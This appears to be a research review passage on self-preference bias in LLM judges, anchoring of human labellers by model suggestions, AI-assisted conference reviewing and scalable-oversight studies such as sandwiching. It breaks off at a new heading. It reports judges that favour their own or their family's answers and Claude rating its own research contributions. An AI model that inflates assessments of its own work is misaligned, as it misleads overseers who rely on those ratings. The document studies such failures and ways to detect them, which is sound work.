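The largest Qwen model, Qwen2.5-72B, had a legitimate share of 96.6% on MATH500, meaning that nearly all of its votes for its own answers were correct. But its harmful rate was 86%, so it usually chose its own answer even when that answer was wrong and the other model's was right. On MMLU its harmful rate was 73%, and stronger models generally had higher harmful rates.

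A high legitimate share doesn't rule out bias. A judge that always chose its own answer, and was right on 95% of the disputed questions, would have a legitimate share of 95%. Its harmful rate would be 100%, which would reveal the bias. But some of the 86% harmful rate could be due to incompetence rather than bias, because the questions a strong model gets wrong are mostly hard, and a model that can't solve a problem will often misjudge other solutions to it too.

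Most text that model raters judge has no checkable answer. For these cases, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compared each judge with a gold judgement, the majority verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They started from the Bradley-Terry model. If δ is the real difference in quality between the judge's answer and its rival's, and b is the bonus that the judge gives its own work, the judge picks itself with probability σ(δ + b), while an unbiased judge would do so with probability σ(δ). Their measure, the DBG score, is the average difference:

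DBG = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

In practice, this score is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the gold judges give them. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct slightly underrated its answers when comparing them with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. It preferred its own 52.3% of the time, but the gold judges preferred them 54.5% of the time. Small models were far more biased, with a score of 41.7 points for the Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, compared with 2.1 points for the one with 14 billion.

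The two studies seem to disagree about whether larger models are more biased, but they measure different things. The harmful rate covers only cases where the judge's own answer is worse, which become rarer as models improve, while the DBG score averages over all cases.

I would not read much into a DBG score of two or three points, since the gold judges agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 test items.

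The very high scores could also come from models that write poor answers and judge at random. A judge that picks winners at random gives itself a win rate of 50%. If the gold judges give it 8%, its DBG score is 42 points, even though it has no self-preference.

### Comparing the judge's mistakes about itself and others

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, proposed a control for bad judging. They take a question on which the judge's answer lost to a reference answer, find another model whose answer also lost, and have the judge compare that answer with the same reference. The measure of self-preference is then

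excess = P(judge votes for its own losing answer) − P(judge votes for the peer's losing answer)

Suppose a judge picks its own wrong answer over a correct one 60% of the time, and picks a peer model's equally wrong answer 55% of the time. The judge errs almost as often when neither answer is its own, so self-preference can explain only the 5-point difference. Earlier methods would have reported a harmful self-preference rate of 60%.

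Roytburg and colleagues applied this to four earlier experiments, including those of Panickssery and both Chen groups, with 37,448 comparisons in total. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods had measured. The average conceals large differences between judges:

| Judge and task | Votes for its own losing answer | Excess over a peer's losing answer |
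|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, general instructions (AlpacaEval) | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| Gemma-2-9B, general instructions (AlpacaEval) | 43.5% | +22.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, maths (MATH500) | 28.3% | −2.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths (MATH500) | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B, knowledge (MMLU) | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

The smallest model in the table behaves like the coin-flipper, but more than a third of the apparent bias remains for Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B. (The 54.1% for Qwen2.5-72B is well below the harmful rate of 86% on the same benchmark. Part of the gap may arise because Roytburg and colleagues average the judge's probabilities, whereas Chen, Wei and colleagues count its final verdicts.) Among the Qwen2.5 models on MMLU, the excess rises steadily with size, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 points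 at 72 billion. The Qwen figure for maths is based on only 20 questions, but the MMLU trend suggests that stronger judges may really be more biased about their own mistakes.

GPT-4 is one of the models that made self-preference a well-known finding, but here it shows the opposite pattern. On both news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for their own losing summaries 18 to 23 points less often than for other models' losing summaries. This doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4 was biased against its own work. The control only ensures that both summaries lost, and one losing summary can be much better than another, whereas two wrong answers to a maths problem are about equally wrong.

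Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, avoided this problem by comparing answers of nearly equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers of 20 newer models to 100 prompts, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 out of 10. Each model then judged its own answer against an equal one twice, with the order swapped the second time. The researchers measured how often the model chose its own answer both times. From this they subtracted how often it chose the same answer both times when comparing answers from two other models, one of which had been arbitrarily designated as the answer to count.

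Of 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant difference. LongCat-Flash-Chat, for example, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%.

I don't think the baseline used by Yang and colleagues removes general preferences, such as one for long answers, though they argue that it does. If either answer in a pair can be the designated one, the baseline comes to roughly half of the judge's consistent verdicts, whatever the judge prefers. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them would still appear to favour itself. The control that Roytburg and colleagues use can have the same problem if the peer writes in a different style from the judge. Whether a judge prefers long answers or its own may not matter much for the fairness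 of a benchmark, since its own answers gain either way, but the two preferences call for different remedies.

### Blind ratings and labelled ratings

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) prevented raters from recognising a model by its writing style. They gave ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same list of 200 one-sentence story elements and asked for the 20 most useful for a single story. Each model made 30 selections, and all ten then rated all 300 selections on originality, coherence and two other criteria, using a scale from 1 to 7. The selections still differed enough for a simple classifier to identify the model that made them 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

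When the selections were unlabelled, some models rated their own much higher than others' (Kimi K2.6 by 1.09 points, GPT-5.5 by 0.86) and some rated them lower (Grok 4.3 by 0.67). But other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly, so Chae and colleagues fitted a regression that adjusted for how harshly each judge scored and how good each model's selections were. After this adjustment, judges scored their own selections 0.18 points higher on average. When the researchers excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, the difference fell to 0.003.

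Dropping inconvenient judges after the fact would normally be suspicious, but it makes sense here because a judge that rates everything highly also overrates its own weak selections. A second analysis kept all ten judges, let the self-preference bonus vary between them, and again found no significant average effect. The bonus varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points, so individual judges may still have favoured or penalised their own selections by half a point.

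Chae and colleagues then took pairs of selections that a judge had rated almost equally, one made by the judge and one by another model, and had the judge rate them again with labels. Each selection was labelled once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", so half of the labels were false. Selections scored 0.43 points higher when labelled as the judge's own. The selection's true source changed the score by 0.02 points, which was not significant.

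All ten judges scored work higher when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as someone else's. Six both raised scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the other label. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them. When Panickssery and colleagues tested swapped labels in 2024, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured work labelled as their own on one news dataset, but there was no clear effect on the other.

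Because lists of story elements are unusual material to grade, Chae and colleagues repeated the labelled test with 90 research proposals, after using another model to even out their style. The "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. The label effect thus seems to carry over to ordinary text, although it is smaller there. The null result of the blind test is harder to generalise, because ordinary text contains the stylistic cues that the story task removed.

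### Judges from the same family

A company that avoids having a model grade itself may still use a judge from the same model family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested whether this helps the model being graded, using Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders, for 9,312 judgements in total. No judge was given its own answers to grade.

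The natural way to measure family preference is to take one judge and compare its support for its own family with its support for the others. Support here means the average share of wins, with ties counted as half. This measure mostly reflects how good the family's answers are, because even a fair judge gives the strongest family the most wins. Awuni and colleagues instead take one candidate family and compare the support it gets from its own judge with the support it gets from the other three:

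| Candidate family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Family preference | Natural but misleading measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points | about 6 points |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points | 16.0 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points | −0.4 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points | about 6 points |

Qwen's and Yi's judges favour their own families equally, but the misleading measure makes Qwen's look heavily biased and Yi's look fair because Yi's answers are weaker. The average preference for a judge's own family is 6.7 points. That is large for a benchmark, since neighbouring models in the top ten of the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard typically differ by about one point, though the two figures are on different scales.

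Familiar wording may be part of the cause. Based on the judges' own probability estimates, text from their model family was about twice as predictable per token as text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to a regression, the family effect shrank by 61%. They don't claim that predictability causes the preference, because text could be both predictable and better. Adding human quality verdicts to the regression left the family effect almost unchanged, but the two human annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 items. The study covers four model families, all from 2024, and no closed models such as GPT or Claude.

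### Position, length and the usual remedies

The order of two answers can matter more than who wrote them. In the family study, judges changed their verdict in 55.4% of cases when the two answers swapped places. Random variation alone can't produce a rate that high, because a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability p each time changes its verdict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. Gemma changed its verdict in 78.8% of cases, the same rate as a judge that ignored the content and chose the first answer 88% of the time.

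Newer models vary widely in how often they keep the same verdict after the two answers are swapped. Doubling the baseline rate for Yang and colleagues' equal-quality pairs gives rough estimates of 84% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 68% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 16% for the small Llama-3.1-8B. All three would probably be more consistent on ordinary pairs, because equal-quality pairs are the hardest case.

Running every comparison in both orders cancels a steady preference for one position, but it doesn't recover the verdicts the judge would have given without that preference, because contradictory verdicts usually become ties. These ties can also hide other biases. When Awuni and colleagues looked only at pairs with consistent verdicts, family preference rose from 6.7 points to 21.1. This shows that ties can make a panel look fairer than it is, but 21.1 isn't a corrected estimate, because Qwen's judge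 contributed far more of these pairs than Gemma's.

It is less clear how much judges reward length, because recent studies of self-preference mostly control for it without reporting its effect. Chen, Wang and colleagues capped the length of the answers. Awuni and colleagues included the ratio of the two answers' lengths in their regression, and the family effect stayed about as large. Controlling for length stops a model from winning by padding, but it can also penalise an answer that is longer because it is more complete. It also doesn't remove a judge's preference for lists, confident phrasing or other habits that it shares with the model that wrote the answer.

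Hiding authorship removes the label effect that Chae and colleagues measured, and it takes little effort. Developers can easily overlook it when a model improves its own drafts, since a prompt that mentions "your previous answer" supplies the label that raises scores. Removing names leaves the style, from which GPT-4 could often identify its own summaries. Rewriting both answers in a common style addresses this as well. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 do this, the DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. The rewritten answers still differ in content, and the judge no longer grades the text that users would see.

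A mixed panel of judges spreads family preference more evenly across candidates. If a panel of four has one judge from each of four candidate families, every candidate gets one vote in four from its own family. The bonuses don't cancel exactly, because Gemma's judge favours its own family more than Llama's does, but the gap between those two bonuses shrinks from 5 points to a little over 1. A candidate with no judge from its family is still at a disadvantage. In the family study, giving only one of two candidates a related judge changed 18.5% of outcomes compared with the balanced panel. Mixing families also does little to correct errors that all the judges share.

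Changing how a judge reaches its verdict has given less consistent results. Chen, Wei and colleagues reported that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length first. Roytburg and colleagues retested step-by-step reasoning with their control and found that it helped some judges but made several Qwen models more biased. Yang and colleagues had strongly biased judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then took the majority verdict. This reduced bias by 31.5% on average.

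### Claude's ratings of Claude's work

These remedies can be hard to apply. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude carries out, and it notes that its own models made the ratings. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index draws on Slack messages and other internal records and uses a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Claude "leads" a task at AL4, where it completes most of the work from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

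None of the experiments above tests this situation directly, because the raters here estimate Claude's contribution rather than the quality of an answer. But the raters can't be blind to Claude's involvement, since the records have to show what it did. They also have to use judgement to separate AL3 from AL4. At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction, and Mint reports that AL3 and AL4 together cover more than 90% of the work. If the raters wrongly rated one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4, the true share of AI-led work would be about 19%.

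An error of that size would not explain the whole rise. If much of the work had already been at AL3 in February, the same raters would have reported far more than 1%. A growing number of borderline tasks or a change of rating model between the two dates could still exaggerate the increase.

Anthropic could check this by having people, or another company's model, rate the same records. It could also have Claude rate similar records in which the AI's contribution is attributed to a different model. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its own employees'. If they regraded even a small random sample, Anthropic could estimate its raters' errors and correct the 26% figure for them.

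## Human raters who are shown a model's suggestion

Regrading a sample of Anthropic's records would be a much weaker check if the outside evaluators could see Claude's ratings, because anchoring would probably pull their ratings toward Claude's and make Claude look more accurate. Showing raters a model's answer, which data-labelling teams call pre-annotation, is still common because checking a draft label seems quicker than producing one. Two large experiments from 2025 tested pre-annotation on crowdworkers, one with ambiguous material and the other with questions that have a definite answer.

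### Labelling with suggestions in view

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers label excerpts from community conversations. The main dataset was 200 excerpts in which New Yorkers talked about COVID-19 and their vaccine decisions. Each excerpt went to five workers, who ticked whichever of 20 labels applied, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism" of the vaccine.

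A control group saw only the excerpt. Three other groups also saw labels from GPT-4 (the November 2023 version). One saw a line of suggested labels, another saw the same line with a note that the labels came from AI, and the third saw the suggested labels already highlighted in the form. A fifth group saw suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers also repeated the control and the line without the note on 200 excerpts from conversations in Boston.

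The groups shown suggestions took longer than the control group, although Schroeder and colleagues had predicted that suggestions would save time. The control group spent 54 seconds per excerpt, compared with 66 for the group with highlighted labels, 78 to 79 for the two groups with GPT-4's list, and 91 for the group with Llama's. Some of the extra time probably went on answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were, which only the assisted groups had to do. So the experiment doesn't prove that suggestions slow people down, but there was no sign that they save time. The assisted groups on the New York data did report more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, with small to medium effects.

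The labels changed far more than the speed. Schroeder and colleagues calculated the share of the model's suggested labels that the human group also applied, requiring three, four or all five of the annotators to agree:

| Annotators who had to apply the label | No suggestions shown | GPT-4's suggestions shown | Llama's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% | 65% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% | 53% |
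| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% | 30% |

The control group's column gives its overlap with GPT-4's labels. An unassisted majority left out 60% of the labels GPT-4 proposed, while an assisted majority left out 13–19%. If the groups were otherwise alike, seeing the suggestions led the majority to accept roughly 70–80% of the labels it would have left out. All five annotators agreed most often when GPT-4's labels were already highlighted. Telling annotators that the tags came from AI did not notably change how helpful they found them.

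Reminders may also account for part of the increase, alongside anchoring. People choosing among 20 labels overlook some that apply, and a suggestion can remind them. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling in several languages, annotators missed the label "vegetarian" on an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", and a language model caught it. Schroeder and colleagues had no gold labels for their excerpts, so it is unknown how much of the shift in their experiment came from reminders and how much from undue influence.

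The study included check questions to test whether annotators still understood the task, and the failure rate of 11.6% didn't change significantly with assistance. But these were questions on which almost everyone had agreed in a pilot, and anchoring is most likely on ambiguous ones.

Either way, the conclusions someone would draw from the data changed. One label marked speakers who based their vaccine decision on data or research. The control group applied it to 4 of the 200 excerpts, making it the rarest of the three personal motivations. The group that saw GPT-4's plain list applied it to 19, tying it for second. GPT-4 used the label on only 12 excerpts, so if both counts are right, the annotators didn't merely copy it. Perhaps seeing the label suggested for some excerpts made them look for it in others.

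### Scoring a model on labels it suggested

Once annotators have seen a model's suggestions, their labels are no longer an independent test of that model. Suppose a model's labels match those of unassisted raters on 70 of 100 yes/no items. Now the raters see its suggestions, and in 40% of the 30 cases where they would have differed, they adopt the model's answer. This moves 12 items from disagreement to agreement, and the model now appears to match people 82% of the time. In general,

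measured agreement = a + (1 − a) × s

where a is the agreement with unassisted raters and s is the share of would-be disagreements in which raters adopt the suggestion.

The model gave the same 100 answers in both cases, so its accuracy is unchanged, but the human labels may have become more or less accurate. If the model was right on all 12 items whose labels changed, the labels are 12 points more accurate. If it was right on six, their accuracy is the same, and if it was wrong on all 12, they are 12 points less accurate. Measured agreement is 82% in all three cases.

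Poor models gain the most from this. With the same 40% rate of adoption, a model that really matches people on half of the items would appear to match them on 70%, while one that really matches them on 90% would rise only to 94%. A competing model's score can also fall. Suppose a second model also matches unassisted raters on 70% of items, but its disagreements with them are unrelated to the first model's. Of the 12 labels that changed, it agreed with the original answer on about 8.4 and agrees with the new one on about 3.6. Its score therefore falls to about 65%, 17 points below the first model's, although the two are equally good.

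Schroeder and colleagues measured the first of these effects by scoring GPT-4's labels with F1, which penalises both wrong and missing labels. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unassisted majority and 0.79 against the labels of annotators who had seen GPT-4's list. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the annotators had seen Llama's list. As the formula would suggest, the largest gains were mostly on labels where the model's score was initially low. For trust in community organisations, GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.82, but for discussion of life after the pandemic it was 0.81 in both cases.

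A team can accidentally test a model against labels the model influenced if it has people approve the model's labels to save effort and later reuses the approved labels as a benchmark. Measuring agreement between annotators, the usual quality check, wouldn't reveal the problem, because annotators who have all seen the same suggestions also agree more with each other.

### Suggestions with known errors

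In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) chose a task with definite answers so they could tell whether people were right to accept a suggestion. Each of 2,784 crowdworkers looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a claim above it, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", which the worker had to accept or reject. (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions along a company's supply chain.) The researchers wrote the claims by hand, without using an AI, and planted errors modelled on those that language models had made with similar tables.

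People caught some types of error much more often than others. They caught 82% of slips such as two swapped digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or scope, but only 31% of errors that they could spot only if they understood the rules for what counts as a company's emissions.

Beck and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment had no group without suggestions, so we can't attribute all the missed errors to over-reliance. People who don't know the rules would probably struggle with those tables even without a suggestion. On one table, from BlackBerry, the suggestion was correct but took specialist knowledge to confirm, and 79% of participants rejected it, which is the opposite of anchoring.

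Beck and colleagues also randomly varied the conditions. Whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong had no clear effect on how people handled the remaining seven. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants didn't help. Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions and missed more errors, which is the result the abstract emphasises. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), although that difference disappeared in a regression with further controls. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to reject suggestions, which is harmful only if missed errors are worse than false alarms. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them.

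About 1,200 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation a week earlier. Those with a more favourable view missed more errors and were less accurate overall than sceptics, although sceptics rejected more correct suggestions. Participants who hadn't taken the survey behaved like the more favourable half, so an ordinary group of crowdworkers may lean towards trusting the model.

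It's doubtful that sceptics make better reviewers in general. Four of the seven suggestions that counted towards accuracy were wrong, so a participant who rejected everything would have scored 57%, only about ten points below the actual average. With that share of errors, a hypothetical sceptic who catches 75% of errors but rejects 30% of correct suggestions would score 73%, and an enthusiast who catches 60% and rejects 20% would score 69%. If only one suggestion in 20 were wrong, the enthusiast would lead by 79% to 70%. The sceptic would still catch more errors, but would also reject many more correct suggestions.

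### Reviewers at a research conference

Crowdworkers have little at stake and often little expertise. Two studies of the machine learning conference ICLR looked at specialists doing consequential work. They judged research by humans rather than AI output, so the studies are relevant to scalable oversight only by analogy.

The first study, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), was a randomised trial on nearly 45,000 reviews at ICLR 2025. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to receive feedback from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system privately pointed out vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It didn't see the reviewer's scores, suggest a verdict or raise new objections, and reviewers could ignore the feedback.

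Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the effect by leaving out the selected reviews that received no feedback (about 16%), mostly because they were already good enough. Among all selected reviews, at least 22.4% changed, 13 percentage points more than in the control group. Selected reviews grew by 21 words on average and control reviews by 7. Because the assignment was random, the 14-word difference is a causal effect. Thakkar and colleagues also report that reviewers who revised after feedback added 80 words, but that figure partly reflects who chose to revise, since conscientious reviewers would probably have added more anyway.

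The revisions seem to have been improvements. Two AI researchers, who didn't know which version was which, preferred the revised review in 89% of 100 cases. But the sample included only reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions they received, so the result is weak evidence about the typical revision. Authors also wrote 6% longer replies to reviews from the feedback group.

Scores and acceptance rates hardly changed. During the review period, 8.1% of reviewers who received feedback edited at least one score, compared with 7.5% of the control group, and the average change in scores didn't differ significantly. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% for papers with none. That difference wasn't significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives a 95% confidence interval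 for the difference of about −0.3 to +3.3 percentage points.

Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Review Lottery*, studied reviewers at ICLR 2024 who had used AI on their own initiative. They ran 28,028 reviews through GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text. After subtracting the detector's false alarm rate on reviews from before ChatGPT, they estimated that at least 15.8% of the reviews were AI-assisted. AI-assisted reviews scored papers an average of 0.14 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 10, than human reviews of the same papers. When an AI-assisted and a human review of the same paper gave different scores, the AI-assisted one was higher 53.4% of the time.

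The study estimated the effect on acceptance by pairing each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a paper that had none. Paired papers had similar content, the same number of reviews, and the same scores on all but one review. Papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted, and 4.9 points more likely if their other scores were borderline.

Russo Latona and colleagues describe these differences as causal effects, but only the 2025 trial supports a causal claim. Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers but not between reviewers. A reviewer who uses a language model may be busier, less familiar with the topic or more generous, and might have given the higher score without it. A detector also cannot distinguish a reviewer who had a model polish the grammar from one who had it write the whole review.

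The study's sensitivity analysis shows that a weak hidden factor could undo the acceptance result. Without such a factor, the two papers in a matched pair are equally likely to have received the AI-assisted review. For borderline papers, the result stops being statistically significant if a hidden factor shifts those chances from 50/50 to slightly beyond 52/48. ICLR reviewers bid for the papers they want, so a shift this small is easy to imagine.

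The two studies are consistent with each other. The trial's results don't rule out the 3.1-point effect from 2024, and the kind of help was different. A reviewer who lets a model draft the review may adopt the model's overall opinion, while the 2025 system only asked reviewers to explain their own.

### Controls that can detect the influence

Comparing assisted raters with a randomly assigned unassisted group gives the most direct estimate of how suggestions affect labels, speed and agreement. The amount of unassisted labelling this requires depends on how small an effect the developer needs to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 70% to 82%, at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 200 independently rated items in each group. Detecting a rise from 70% to 73% takes about 3,500 in each group. The assignment has to be random because people who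 choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, as in the ICLR 2024 study. The comparison shows only the average effect, and the developer still needs gold labels to find out whether the assisted labels are better or worse.

Developers can also record each rater's own judgement before revealing the suggestion, and then allow a revision. This judge-first design shows which verdicts changed, and with gold labels the developer can count how many changes were corrections and how many were new mistakes. The first judgements remain usable for scoring the model, since the suggestion can't have influenced them. However, every rater still does the full job unaided, which removes most of the hoped-for saving. People may also defend an answer they have already given, so the design could underestimate the influence of suggestions that appear from the start.

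Judge-first designs still benefit from a control group. The ICLR 2025 trial was effectively judge-first, because reviewers received feedback only after submitting a complete review. In the control group, 9.4% of reviewers revised their reviews without receiving any feedback. Without that group, Thakkar and colleagues might have attributed every revision to the feedback.

*WhoSaidIt* also revealed the model's output only after annotators had made their initial judgements, to avoid anchoring. An expert then reviewed a subset focused on cases where the annotators and the model disagreed, and the expert's decisions became the reference labels. This review can bring the circularity back. If the expert reopens only disagreements on yes/no labels, every change brings the reference closer to the model, and nobody rechecks the mistakes that the annotators and the model share. In the earlier example,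 an expert who sided with the model on 12 of the 30 disagreements would again raise agreement from 70% to 82%. The new labels may well be more accurate, but the model's score on them is still biased upwards. Having the expert also review a random sample of the agreements, without knowing who gave which label, would show how many shared mistakes remain.

Developers can also plant wrong suggestions on items whose answers they already know, as Beck and colleagues did. This is the only one of the three designs that reliably produces enough errors to study when the model is usually right, and it can identify raters who approve everything. It requires gold labels and some deception, and the developer has to throw away raters' labels on the planted items. Judging individual raters also takes many planted errors, because a rater who misses 6 of 20 could plausibly have a true miss rate anywhere from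 about 10% to 50%.

The planted errors have to resemble the model's real ones. In the emissions task, raters caught about four in five swapped digits but fewer than one in three of the errors that required knowing the rules, so a developer who planted only swapped digits would have overestimated how well raters catch errors. The frequency of planted errors matters too, because raters who see an error in every second item may stay more alert than those who see one in a hundred.

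A study that planted errors in the suggestions and also had an unassisted group rate the same items would show how many of the raters' errors the wrong suggestions caused, a question Beck and colleagues had to leave open. If unassisted raters got 80% of the rule-based items right, compared with 31% of those who saw a wrong suggestion, the suggestion would be causing most of the errors. If they got only 35% right, hiding the suggestion would barely help, and the raters would need to be trained or replaced with experts.

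## Judging with the help of an unreliable model

The crowdworkers in Beck and colleagues' experiment could check a suggestion only against the table in front of them. A rater who can question the model, or look up its claims online, should be more likely to catch its mistakes. In 2022, a team led by Anthropic found that people who chatted with an unreliable model answered hard questions better than the model alone or people without it. Later experiments with stronger models did not reproduce this gain, and a reanalysis of the 2022 data suggests that part of the original gain came from something other than checking the model.

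### Sandwiching

If a model knows more than its supervisors, nobody can easily tell whether the supervision worked. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this problem called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which the model does better than lay people but worse than experts. The lay people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts then grade the result. For example, people without medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a language model, and doctors would then check the advice. A method that works in this test might also work on tasks where no expert could check the result. Researchers still use the design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts direct a model that writes software requirements, and expert evaluators judge the documents.

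In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. The model was an Anthropic assistant with 52 billion parameters, far weaker than 2026 models.

Participants did two tasks, both with four answer options per question. MMLU consists of exam questions from school to professional level, many of which require specialist knowledge. QuALITY asks about stories of around 5,000 words, which usually take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Bowman and colleagues allowed only five minutes, so participants had to rely on the model to find the relevant passages. Each participant answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it.

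| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY (5 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tasks, a person with the model beat even the stricter baseline, the model's own best score, by about ten points.

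Bowman and colleagues had only five participants per task and excluded one from each. The excluded participants scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY without help, better than the model. Excluding them makes sense because a sandwiching experiment needs lay people who do worse than the model. But they were also the people a weaker assistant was most likely to hold back, so excluding them probably made the average benefit of assistance look larger.

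Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which a real overseer wouldn't. This might have taught them when to trust the model, but their accuracy with the model rose by only 0.7% on average from the first half of the questions to the second.

Confidence was a bigger problem, because access to the model raised participants' average confidence on MMLU from 54% to 80%, more than it raised their accuracy. When Bowman and colleagues combined the four participants' votes, 84 of the 100 answers reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those were right. The group was therefore almost certain about roughly 16 of its 22 wrong answers. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false claims that sounded plausible and did not consider the method good enough for high-stakes use.

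### Answer what you know and copy the rest

In Bowman and colleagues' study, participants said they had asked the model for specific facts before asking for an answer, asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, and restarted the conversation to see whether its claims changed. If these techniques produced the gain, they might also work on stronger models.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reexamined the transcripts and suggest that participants often used a simpler strategy, answering the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a correct answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one. They did best on questions where they sent no messages. The pattern also appeared in a replication that Bowman's team had run with a stronger model, where the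 averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

A rough calculation shows how much this strategy could achieve. Suppose people either know the answer or guess among the four options. An unaided score of 57.2% then means they know about 43% of the answers. If they keep those and copy the model on the rest, and the model is right on 57.2% of the rest, they score about 76%. That is close to the 75.4% that Bowman and colleagues observed, even though nobody in this calculation catches a mistake by questioning the model. The close match is partly luck, because the model probably did worse than average on the questions people couldn't answer. Still, the calculation shows that people can beat the model by ten points without much skill at overseeing it.

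The transcripts don't prove that participants used this strategy. Hard questions would lead to longer conversations and more wrong answers even if everyone cross-examined the model carefully. Recchia and colleagues claim only that deferral may explain some of the gain.

Deferral works when people know things that the model doesn't, and this advantage shrinks as models improve. Suppose the model is now right on 95% of questions. If people still use their own answers on the 43% of questions they feel sure about, and those answers are always right, the pair scores 97%. If only 90% of those answers are right, the pair scores 93%, which is worse than the model alone. In both cases, nobody catches the model's mistakes on the other 57% of questions, which are the ones that need scalable oversight because people can't judge the answers unaided.

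The strategy explains the QuALITY result less well. Participants didn't know the story beforehand, and five minutes was too short to read it. The number of messages was also almost the same before correct and wrong answers (4.53 and 4.54). Participants reported asking the model for a quotation that contained the answer, or searching the story for a distinctive word the model had mentioned, and then reading that part themselves. They were checking the model's answer against the text, which works because confirming a passage is quicker than finding it. But many tasks have no short, trustworthy text to check against. In the Wen study, which also used QuALITY stories, readers often approved wrong answers when a model argued for them.

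### Questioning GPT-3.5

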